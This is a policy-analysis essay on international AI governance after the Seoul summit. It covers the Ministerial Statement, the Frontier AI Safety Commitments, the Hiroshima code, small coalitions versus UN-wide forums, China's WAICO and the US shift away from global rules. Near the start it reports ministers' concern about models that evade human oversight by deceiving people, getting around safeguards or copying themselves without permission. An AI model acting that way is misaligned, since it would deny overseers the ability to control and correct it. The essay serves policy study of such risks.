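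On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted the Ministerial Statement. Although more governments signed it than the leaders' Declaration, it is much more specific about dangerous capabilities. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of models able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission.

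Ministers also accepted that governments have a role in creating frameworks to manage these risks, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of models developed on their territory. They listed factors an assessment might consider besides capability, including a model's safeguards and the larger system that contains it. The rest of the statement covers innovation and inclusivity, including small companies' access to AI resources, low-power chips, digital skills and the participation of developing countries.

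In the most ambitious passage, ministers said they planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, describes this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". But the ministers only described a plan and an "ambition", and set no thresholds themselves.

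### What companies promised

Companies promised more. On the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

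In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (archived in full by AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. Each framework was to be built around thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it.

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. Under the Commitments, the company should explain how it chose that threshold and give examples of situations that would cross it. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". It should assess the model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training, and monitor how close the model is to the threshold.

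The company also has to explain how it will keep the risk within the threshold. It might change the model's behaviour to make it refuse dangerous requests, or protect the unreleased weights more strictly to stop anyone from stealing them and removing the safeguards. It should continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would be below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

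This is a stronger promise than anything in the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists similar dangers for developers to pay attention to but does not tie a particular test result to a decision to stop. Its weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. Tech Monitor pointed out at the time that the 16 companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds. A company could therefore choose one so high that no model would ever reach it. Companies may also change their approach later if they publicly explain what they changed and why.

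The remaining promises make it somewhat easier for outsiders to check on the companies. Companies should assign staff and resources to the work and report publicly on how they are carrying it out. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. They should also explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by stating that none do.

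### Why Seoul had two groups of signatories

The split between ten countries and 27 had a precedent at Bletchley. The same ten countries and the EU joined the testing agreement there and later signed the Seoul Declaration. According to CSIS, the Seoul organisers followed the British invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting.

The leaders' group may have been kept small because testing advanced models involves sensitive information, which governments would share only with countries they trust and consider technically capable. The wording of the Bletchley testing agreement supports this reading. But capability cannot explain the whole list, since CSIS named only five of the ten countries as having or planning a safety institute. Political trust probably mattered more, since seven of the ten belong to the G7, South Korea was co-hosting, and the United States has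 close security ties with the other nine.

The wording also supports this. The leaders promised to promote democratic values and the rule of law, while the ministers, including those from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mentioned neither. The ministers referred to human rights and "shared values" but did not define those values. With two texts, the smaller group could state its political commitments without forcing the larger group to accept them.

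China is absent from the leaders' texts because its leaders were not invited. Its absence from the Ministerial Statement is harder to explain, because China sent representatives to Seoul and the British press release describes them as taking part in that day's discussions on AI safety. The release gives no reason for their not signing.

The statement's wording may partly explain why China did not sign. Ministers wrote that they were "building upon" the priorities that leaders had discussed the day before, so by signing, China would have endorsed the conclusions of a meeting that had excluded it. At Bletchley the order was reversed, with China signing the general declaration on the first day and the smaller group meeting on the second.

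China may also have objected to what ministers agreed at Seoul. At Bletchley it had accepted general language about catastrophic harm, but at Seoul ministers recognised a role for governments in promoting outside evaluations of models developed in their own countries. China has several leading developers, so this would have affected it more than most signatories. Ministers also planned to cooperate through safety institutes, an effort the United States and its partners were leading. But the ministers' commitments were loose enough for almost any government to accept, and Beijing did not stop Zhipu.ai from making more specific promises about thresholds.

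Another possibility is that some governments simply lacked the time or authority to approve the Ministerial Statement. Brazil and Ireland signed at Bletchley but are also missing from it, while Mexico and New Zealand appear on it for the first time. The EU's signature at least partly covers Ireland, but not Brazil or China.

The reference to the leaders' session seems the best-supported explanation for China's missing signature because it is in the text, but no public statement from Beijing confirms it. The missing signature is therefore weak evidence that China rejects the statement's principles, and better evidence that organisers can lose signatures through the way they arrange a summit, even when the text commits signatories to little.

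### What Seoul took from Bletchley and from Hiroshima

The Seoul texts take more from Bletchley than from Hiroshima. Only the leaders' Declaration mentions the Hiroshima process by name.

| Seoul text | Taken from Bletchley | Taken from Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | Reference to the Bletchley summit; special responsibility of frontier developers; support for safety institutes | Support for putting the code of conduct into practice; acknowledgement of the Friends Group |
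| Statement of Intent | Cooperation on testing; use of the International AI Safety Report | Nothing by name |
| Ministerial Statement | Concern about misuse and loss of control; developers' responsibility; support for further scientific reports | Nothing by name, though the warning about self-copying models has a parallel in the code |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Definition of frontier AI, almost word for word; evaluation before release | Nothing by name, though the opening list of good practices resembles the code |

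The third paragraph of the Seoul Declaration draws on both the Hiroshima and Bletchley processes. Leaders promised to keep helping to put the Hiroshima code into practice, recognised the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers, as the Bletchley signatories had, and noted the companies' new Commitments. They did not explain how the code and the Commitments fit together, although Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others now had reason to follow both.

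The resemblances without a citation are harder to interpret. At the start of the Commitments, companies promised to use red-teaming, guard against insider threats, help people recognise AI-generated content, and report what their models can and cannot do, all of which is also in the Hiroshima code. But the White House had obtained nearly the same promises from seven American companies in July 2023, before the G7 finished its work, so the companies may have been repeating those earlier promises. The source of the warning about self-copying models is also uncertain. It may have come from the G7, which had named self-copying explicitly when the Bletchley signatories had written only of "issues of control", but AI developers and researchers were also discussing it by then.

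The explicit support for the Hiroshima code came from the leaders of a narrow group of ten countries. Seven of these countries belong to the G7 and had approved the code themselves. The other three were Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

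## The case for starting with like-minded countries

Ten governments and the EU back the Hiroshima code. Advocates of small coalitions see this as a sensible first stage, in which a few countries that already trust each other settle the principles and others join later. It is a limited result for anyone who wants a worldwide agreement.

The argument is older than the debate about AI. In *Minilateralism*, a 2009 essay in *Foreign Policy*, Naím complained that no large group of countries had concluded a major agreement for more than a decade. Naím proposed inviting only as many countries as it would take to make a real difference to a given problem. For climate change that meant about 20, because the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. These countries would make a deal among themselves and leave it open to any country willing to follow its rules.

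### The advocates

The most detailed proposals for AI come from the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, which Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, founded in 2019. Officials from Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States meet there with outside experts. They had held 29 dialogues by March 2026, according to Brookings. All seven governments adopted the Seoul Declaration in 2024.

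*Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, published by Brookings in October 2021, sets out the forum researchers' reasons, some of which were economic. If rules are compatible, a company can combine a language model from Canada with video analysis from Japan and sell one product everywhere. Otherwise, it may have to build several versions, which small firms can least afford. The researchers also wanted democracies to defend human rights against what they called techno-authoritarian regimes, such as China's. They did not want identical laws, because countries have different legal traditions and priorities.

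Among their 15 recommendations, these show most clearly how a small group might begin:

- consult one another before adopting national AI policies;
- agree on a single definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology;
- prohibit a few uses at first, such as general "social scoring" of citizens by governments, and lengthen the list as agreement grows;
- write trade rules for AI standards in bilateral or small-group agreements, then try to extend them to the whole World Trade Organization.

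Governments have made the most progress on the definition of AI, which the OECD Council settled in 2023. OECD experts were already working on one when the forum made its proposal, so the forum can claim only part of the credit. Progress on a list of prohibited uses has been much slower, and the Hiroshima texts don't contain one. Both think tanks receive money from Microsoft and other technology companies that would benefit from compatible rules, although Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.

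Japanese officials make a more pragmatic case. On 2 May 2024, Kishida told OECD ministers that the rise of emerging powers had made consensus harder than ever to reach (Kishida, 2024, *Keynote Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Opening Ceremony*). The same day, he launched the Friends Group, arguing that many countries needed a common understanding of a technology that affects all of humanity (*Speech by Prime Minister KISHIDA Fumio at the Generative AI Side Event*). Because the group was voluntary, it did not require all of them to agree. Japan also has a commercial interest, as the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI Diplomacy* lists the global expansion of Japanese AI businesses among the aims of this cooperation.

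Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a much tougher coalition in June 2026. Democracies would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with each other, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate their rules on dangerous models. Less like-minded countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

### Why fewer parties agree more easily

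Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a proposed clause and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of countries, so it falls quickly as the group grows. The last column below shows the acceptance probability each country would need for the whole group to have a 70% chance of agreeing.

| Number of countries | Chance that all accept, at 95% each | Individual chance needed for 70% overall |
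|---|---|---|
| 7, as in the G7 | 0.70 | 95.0% |
| 29, as in GPAI in 2023 | 0.23 | 98.8% |
| 193, as in the UN | 0.00005 | 99.8% |

Real negotiations do not work like this. GPAI's 29 members unanimously agreed on a whole declaration in New Delhi. The G7 agreed on all eleven of its principles, though under these assumptions seven countries deciding independently would do so only about 2% of the time.

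The calculation leaves out the influence governments have on each other. Few want to be the only one to refuse, and many look to an ally before deciding. If every country copied the same leader, the chance of agreement would be 95% however many countries took part.

Negotiators can also soften a clause until the objectors accept it. Adding a few words such as "as appropriate" might raise each country's chance of accepting from 95% to 98.8%, and 29 countries would then be about as likely to agree as seven would be on the original wording. Large groups can therefore agree, but they may have to give up more of the content. This is a better argument for starting small than the raw probabilities, because a small group hopes to keep the demanding clauses.

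The G7 governments have a long history of cooperation, but they could not agree on whether AI rules should be law, which is one of the most important questions about those rules. Yoichi Iida, the Japanese official who led the Hiroshima talks, described the early negotiations in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder cooperation to maximize benefits of genAI* (2023). Japan first wanted all members to share one policy direction and urged the Europeans to recognise the value of a non-binding approach. But the EU was already preparing a binding law, and the two sides struggled to find a compromise. They settled for interoperability between their different systems.

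### Making promises believable

A promise is worth little to governments that expect it to be broken. In a small, lasting group, governments meet often enough to notice when one of them breaks a promise, and the offender risks losing its partners' help on other matters. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI among countries that are already economic and security allies, and less common ground in broader groups.

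Institutions can also supply evidence that participants are keeping their commitments. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, AI companies answer a common questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. Ishiba (2025), in *Video Message by Prime Minister ISHIBA*, told the Friends Group that this would increase transparency and accountability. Lucia Russo of the OECD argued in the Internet Governance Forum's *High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025) that companies must show that they act on the principles. Iida, who was chairing, admitted that the first 20 reports were a little difficult to read. The questionnaire covers organisations rather than states, so governments can learn almost nothing from it about whether other governments are keeping their promises.

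A government that stopped meeting the standards of Amodei's proposed coalition could presumably lose its access to chips, whereas a country that ignores the Hiroshima principles loses at most some goodwill.

But membership does not create trust by itself. In The Diplomat's *Yuichi Hosoya on Japan's G7 Summit* (2023), Hosoya said Japan valued the G7's intimacy because it helped members speak with one voice. He called Russia's admission in 1997 a failure because it did not turn Russia into a like-minded partner. Advocates can take this as a reason to choose founders carefully, but it also counts against their plan to widen the group later, because the last countries to join will usually be the least like-minded.

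### From early texts to later members

Once a text exists, other governments can borrow from it instead of negotiating every phrase again, which is why Kerry and colleagues describe the G7 as an incubator. They trace the OECD principles to a proposal Japan made to G7 ministers in 2016, and the Hiroshima code to promises the White House obtained from AI companies. Iida said in 2025 that Japan's new AI law reflected much of the OECD principles, so at least some of these ideas have moved from a voluntary text into a national statute.

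Countries with few AI rules of their own may find a ready-made text especially useful. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, a World Economic Forum article, Callegari and Alaamer argue that such countries can align with the Hiroshima principles before they are ready to legislate. They report that participants in a 2025 dialogue in Kuala Lumpur saw the Hiroshima process as support for Southeast Asia's own plan for responsible AI.

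The order in which countries join could also affect how strict the agreement is. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) explains why founders might admit members in sequence, according to their preferences. Suppose four countries want a strict rule on testing AI models and six want a weak one. If all ten vote at the start, the weak rule wins. If the four begin alone, they can adopt the strict rule and then invite the others one by one. A reluctant country will join if the benefits of membership outweigh the burden of the rule. The founders keep their majority until the fourth newcomer arrives, and by then the rule may have become routine. The founders could also require more than a simple majority to change the rule.

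The founding of the European Economic Community is a standard example of starting with like-minded countries. Its six original members, the argument goes, could integrate deeply because they left out more reluctant states. Gilligan (2004) recounts this argument but questions whether including more countries has to make an agreement shallower. The trade-off is smaller when members can carry out the same text in different ways. The Hiroshima texts allow this, so a few reluctant countries might have joined the talks without weakening the result much.

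The growth of the Friends Group fits the prediction that others will follow. But it is poor evidence that countries will later join a demanding agreement, because no member of the group had to accept anything like the strict rule in the example.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that a small group writes rules for people it does not represent. Ryan (2026) makes this complaint about Amodei's proposal in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*. A biological weapon made with AI would threaten people in every country, including those with weak health systems and no seat in the coalition. Ryan argues that countries are more likely to comply with rules they helped to write, and that inspectors need access to places outside the coalition. At the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, the Indian official Abhishek Singh likewise said that developing countries had to become stakeholders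 in these discussions because a few companies and countries hold most of the power over AI.

Kerry and colleagues accept that the G7 is "a distinctly narrow and wealthy group", but argue that its members have jurisdiction over many leading developers, a direct responsibility to deal with the risks, and the expertise to do so. This is a good reason for G7 governments to regulate their own companies, but a weaker one for Kenya or Indonesia to adopt the same text, and it does not apply to China's developers. Kerry and colleagues also concede that the G7 needs to involve more governments for legitimacy. The forum's 2021 proposals included money to help people from poorer countries take part in writing technical standards.

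Naím answered that exclusion does less harm than deadlock, and Ryan gives an example that supports this. Negotiators spent a decade on a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty open to all states, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early, but an advocate of small groups could also conclude that governments should not wait for every country to join.

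But it is hard to give newcomers an equal say and still keep the text as the founders wrote it. GPAI chose to give its members an equal say, so any of them can block a stronger text. The Hiroshima process kept its principles unchanged as the Friends Group grew, but most of the group's members had no part in drafting them.

Critics also say that like-minded countries can reach agreement without committing to much. David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, called Hiroshima a "rather incremental" attempt at global regulation in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*. Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission unintentionally gave the critics some support in 2025, when he explained that the EU takes part in international talks partly to make sure the results do not conflict with its own regulation. If every government did the same, they could all sign a text that required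 none of them to change anything.

Advocates answer that compatible rules and shared terms are useful even without identical laws. Lawmakers have put the OECD definition of AI into binding texts, which supports this claim. The Hiroshima principles support it less clearly because they don't require any country to change its laws.

Starting with a small group of countries may also make it harder to bring in others later, as *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned. China's conduct gives this warning some support. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) suggested that China may have held back at Seoul because it saw the process as too Western. In July 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Guey, Bougault and colleagues, in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026),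 interpret the proposal as an attempt to compete with existing bodies by not requiring members to share values. But China has long wanted to write rules for AI, so it might have proposed the organization anyway.

Amodei would overcome such resistance by making membership more attractive and exclusion more damaging. That might work on a country that needs the coalition's chips and has no other supplier. It could also push China to build its own supply chain and coalition.

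Naím's original rule selects the countries whose participation matters most, whether or not they are like-minded. His list for nuclear proliferation included every nuclear power. Kerry and colleagues apply the same logic to military AI, where they think any broad agreement has to begin with the United States and China. For the most capable AI models, the rule would also include China from the start, but it might exclude several members of the Seoul leaders' group that have no leading developer.

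## The case for a forum open to every country

Companies in a few countries build the most capable models, but people almost everywhere use them. UN officials and many governments therefore think every country should have a part in writing the rules, including countries that have no leading developer and do not want to be called like-minded. The two main versions of this view come from the United Nations and China. UN officials want all states to work out common safeguards based on human rights. China has set out to build an organisation that ignores its members' political values and puts economic development first.

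### How the UN counted the missing countries

The best-known evidence for the UN's view comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 had taken part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives, and only seven had taken part in all seven. The body's 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations, and served as individuals rather than for their governments.

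They chose seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's and the G20's AI principles, both from 2019;
- GPAI's 2022 ministerial declaration;
- a G7 ministers' statement from 2023;
- the Bletchley Declaration;
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's convention.

In general, a country counted as a participant only if it had endorsed the text itself, not just because it belonged to the EU or the African Union. The count also left out initiatives limited to one region. By these rules, 21 countries had joined just one initiative, and the 118 that had joined none were very unevenly spread.

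| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 | 0% |

The seven countries in every initiative are the members of the G7. No other country could have been in all of them, because one of the texts is a G7 ministers' statement, which only members could endorse. The figure of 118 is more informative, since it would be the same without that text.

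But the count depends on leaving out the UN's own work, since the Advisory Body openly excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. Every UN member has a seat in the Assembly, so including the resolutions would have reduced the 118 to roughly zero. The count is good evidence that most of Africa and Asia stayed outside the initiatives that richer countries ran, but it does little to show that these countries had no say on AI anywhere. It may still understate how many countries were left out, because a government that signed a finished text at Bletchley counts as included even if it wrote none of it.

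### The argument from shared risk

The Advisory Body argues that, in fairness, people should have a meaningful role in decisions about a technology that affects them. It also makes the practical argument that governments need each other's help to detect and respond to incidents, because a single AI system may involve decisions in several countries. Governments also need to stop one another from weakening safety rules to attract companies.

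At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said that if countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology", while incompatible rules raise costs and protect no one (Johnson, in *From AI to 'killer robots'*). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, pointed to the countries least able to cope. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

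Rich countries have a selfish reason to include poor ones, because an attack that spreads through a poor country's undefended network can reach them too. This argument is strongest for dangers that cross borders and much weaker for questions each country can settle alone, such as how a hospital should use a diagnostic tool. The Advisory Body did not ask for global governance of every aspect of AI.

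The Advisory Body also thought that talks between "non-likeminded countries" could prepare them to cooperate in a global crisis, when governments that distrust each other may suddenly have to share information. Advocates of small, like-minded coalitions instead value the trust that members already have.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. The General Assembly established versions of both in August 2025, according to *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

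The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel presented its first report in Geneva, and *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and all other countries together about 10%. The panel concluded that countries fall behind partly because they cannot influence how AI develops, and that access to finished products does not solve this. It made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought these would politicise its evidence.

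The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, handles policy. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, the AI gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who stressed adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

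Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That can hardly be literally true, given the General Assembly's two resolutions in 2024. The figure is more plausible as a rough count of countries that had never joined an international forum devoted to AI. If so, Geneva did reach most of the countries that the Advisory Body had found missing.

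The Dialogue's main written result was an 18-page summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published in September. The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, are expected to work towards "common understandings" on priority areas, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that. The panel meant to inform the Dialogue has a three-year term, so it could outlast the Dialogue.

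### What governments asked for

Before Geneva, the UN held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, computing power and public institutions to use and supervise AI.

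Many governments may go to the UN more for help than for rules. If so, a universal forum could agree fairly easily on training programmes but still deadlock over limits for frontier developers. But a government that ranks capacity-building first may well rank safety second, and the two goals overlap because a regulator needs trained staff and computing power to test a model, however good the international rules are.

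In a November 2026 brief, the Scientific Panel found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A well-equipped evaluator in Barbados might notice a safeguard failing in Barbadian creole that an evaluator in California is unlikely to catch.

Public funding for AI capacity in developing countries is still small. Guterres described it as "a rounding error" beside private investment. More than 20 countries have supported a UN-backed capacity-building network, and Guterres has proposed a global fund.

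### The Bridgetown Call to Action

On 23 November 2026 the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for China's state news agency Xinhua. The organisers left military uses off the agenda and planned no negotiated outcome.

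The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. In it, participants urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, to guarantee each country a basic level of computing power.

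Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework and to develop it within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that cannot carry these out alone. Gill had explained beforehand that it would not be a treaty or a regulation, and that each country could use it to build its own safety arrangements. Even if every state accepted the framework, it would not be legally binding, though states might later follow it in practice.

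The most distinctive demand came from Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. Asked whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, Mottley agreed and said this had to be a condition of sale. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Seoul texts give such a right to a country that only buys AI. Most of the governments that wrote those texts were thinking about developers on their own territory, and Barbados has none. Mottley's demand supports the UN's argument better than the count of 118 does, because it suggests that wider participation could change what the rules contain as well as who signs them.

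The Bridgetown meeting was invitation-only, so its Call to Action does not show that all 193 states agree. The proposed framework will also lose its main sponsor when Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

### China's alternative

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) offers countries membership without any political test. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reported the official case that the organisation responds to the Global South's call to close the "digital and intelligent divide" and promotes inclusive development. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping made much the same argument at the launch in July 2026.

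A country can need doctors, teachers and engineers who know how to use AI whatever its system of government, and people living under an authoritarian government may not have chosen it. Rules for frontier developers also do little for a country without reliable access to computing power. Guey and colleagues compared the stated aims of fifteen instruments and institutions and found that none of the Western-led ones put development at the centre, so China is responding to a real gap.

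Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan were among the Asian signatories. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also names Ethiopia and Cameroon. The total reached 37 when Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 30 and 31 July, as the Beijing news site 千龙网 reported in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

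Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that members would come mainly from developing countries and that few would also belong to GPAI. Both predictions look right so far, although Brazil and Serbia belong to GPAI.

Several WAICO signatories also belong to groups led by the US or its allies. Brunei, Laos and Viet Nam are in the Hiroshima Friends Group, and Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, weeks before signing. These governments were evidently not choosing China's approach over everyone else's when they joined WAICO, and may simply want whatever training, technology and goodwill each group offers.

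### WAICO's powers and money

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It also covers the organisation's functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. A state television report carried in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the southern Chinese news site 海口网, describes three areas of work. The first and most important is capacity-building, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging open-source projects. The third is supporting the UN's role in governing AI.

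None of this involves regulation. The report describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and assures countries that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development. WAICO therefore seems to have no power to inspect developers or penalise members. This makes it easy to join, but leaves it with little to offer a government worried about dangerous models from abroad.

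Chinese officials announced no budget at the signing and did not explain what members would pay. Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, or about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, but this was a Chinese pledge separate from WAICO's budget. In July the organisation had not yet started work, and China said only that it would be running as soon as possible.

### What critics say about WAICO

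At a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI, speakers said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones. They also suggested that China had so far done more for other countries' capabilities by releasing open-source models than by making diplomatic promises.

These critics came from a forum of like-minded countries, so they were judging a rival forum. Their point about Africa is only partly fair, because ten African countries made up a third of the original signatories, a larger share than at Bletchley, where three of 28 were African. Their complaint about commitments is harder to answer, although it also applies to the Hiroshima Friends Group.

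Open membership also does not guarantee wide membership. WAICO had 37 signatories at the end of July, fewer than the 66 members of the Friends Group, which supports principles that mention democracy. The like-minded bodies seem to apply their values tests less strictly than they are written, since GPAI admitted Saudi Arabia. These tests, which China left out of WAICO, may therefore have kept out fewer countries than China's argument implies.

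Open membership also does not ensure equal influence. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has far more AI to offer than most other members, so it could dominate even if each country has one vote. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, but he also said that "a handful of countries" could not govern AI, a warning that applies to China as much as to the G7.

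### The lowest common denominator

The main objection to a universal forum is that 193 governments will agree only on what the most reluctant of them can accept. The Center on International Cooperation, which supports the Global Dialogue, concedes much of this, saying that the inclusiveness that makes the UN legitimate also makes substantial agreement harder.

A forum open to every country does not need unanimity, because the UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote. But its resolutions on AI are not binding, and outvoting the countries where the leading developers are based would do little to change how those developers behave.

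A better reply from defenders is that a universal forum does not have to write every rule itself. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), a commentary from a London think tank, explains an idea from Geneva called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". Smaller coalitions would work on particular problems, such as detecting deepfakes or pooling computing power, and the UN would connect them and help other countries adopt the results. Countries that were ready could act without waiting for the rest, which would still know what the coalitions were doing.

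Something like this was already visible at the Bridgetown summit. Norway and Finland had issued a call to keep frontier models under human control, with the support of 32 states and the European Commission, and participants urged others to back it. President Emmanuel Macron of France presented the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government had signed, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access.

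As a first step, Chatham House suggests that coalitions of states could aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, an idea that Costa Rica raised in Geneva. Members would agree on shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing models in many languages. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kenya and later in Peru. With a common form for reporting incidents, the two regulators could quickly see that the fault was the same, even if their laws on chatbots had nothing else in common. Even a weak text of this kind could be useful, as the OECD's definition of AI has been.

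Under this reply, coalitions would again write the demanding rules, which is part of what advocates of small groups want. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who can see the work and join in early. A country that has followed a coalition's talks from the start can object before the text is final, which most members of the Hiroshima Friends Group could not do.

Chatham House acknowledges that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and that if governments handle it badly, it could add to the fragmentation it is meant to reduce. Participants in the Forum for Cooperation on AI also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses a model whose weights anyone can download.

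## The United States' case for partnership without new global rules

The US government no longer shares the aim behind the G7, UN and early summit texts. Under President Joe Biden, it approved the Hiroshima code and signed the declarations at Bletchley and Seoul. Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, officials have argued that international rules for AI would do more harm than good. They have instead built their own coalition around supply chains, investment and American technology.

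### From safety to opportunity

Vice President J.D. Vance set the new direction at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement. He warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) described Vance's speech as an effort to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

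The White House set out a fuller policy in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Officials supported cooperation among like-minded nations but complained that too many efforts in bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the G7 had led to burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or standards influenced by Chinese companies. They proposed selling the full range of American AI technology, from chips to models and applications, to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, because they feared those countries would otherwise buy from rivals.

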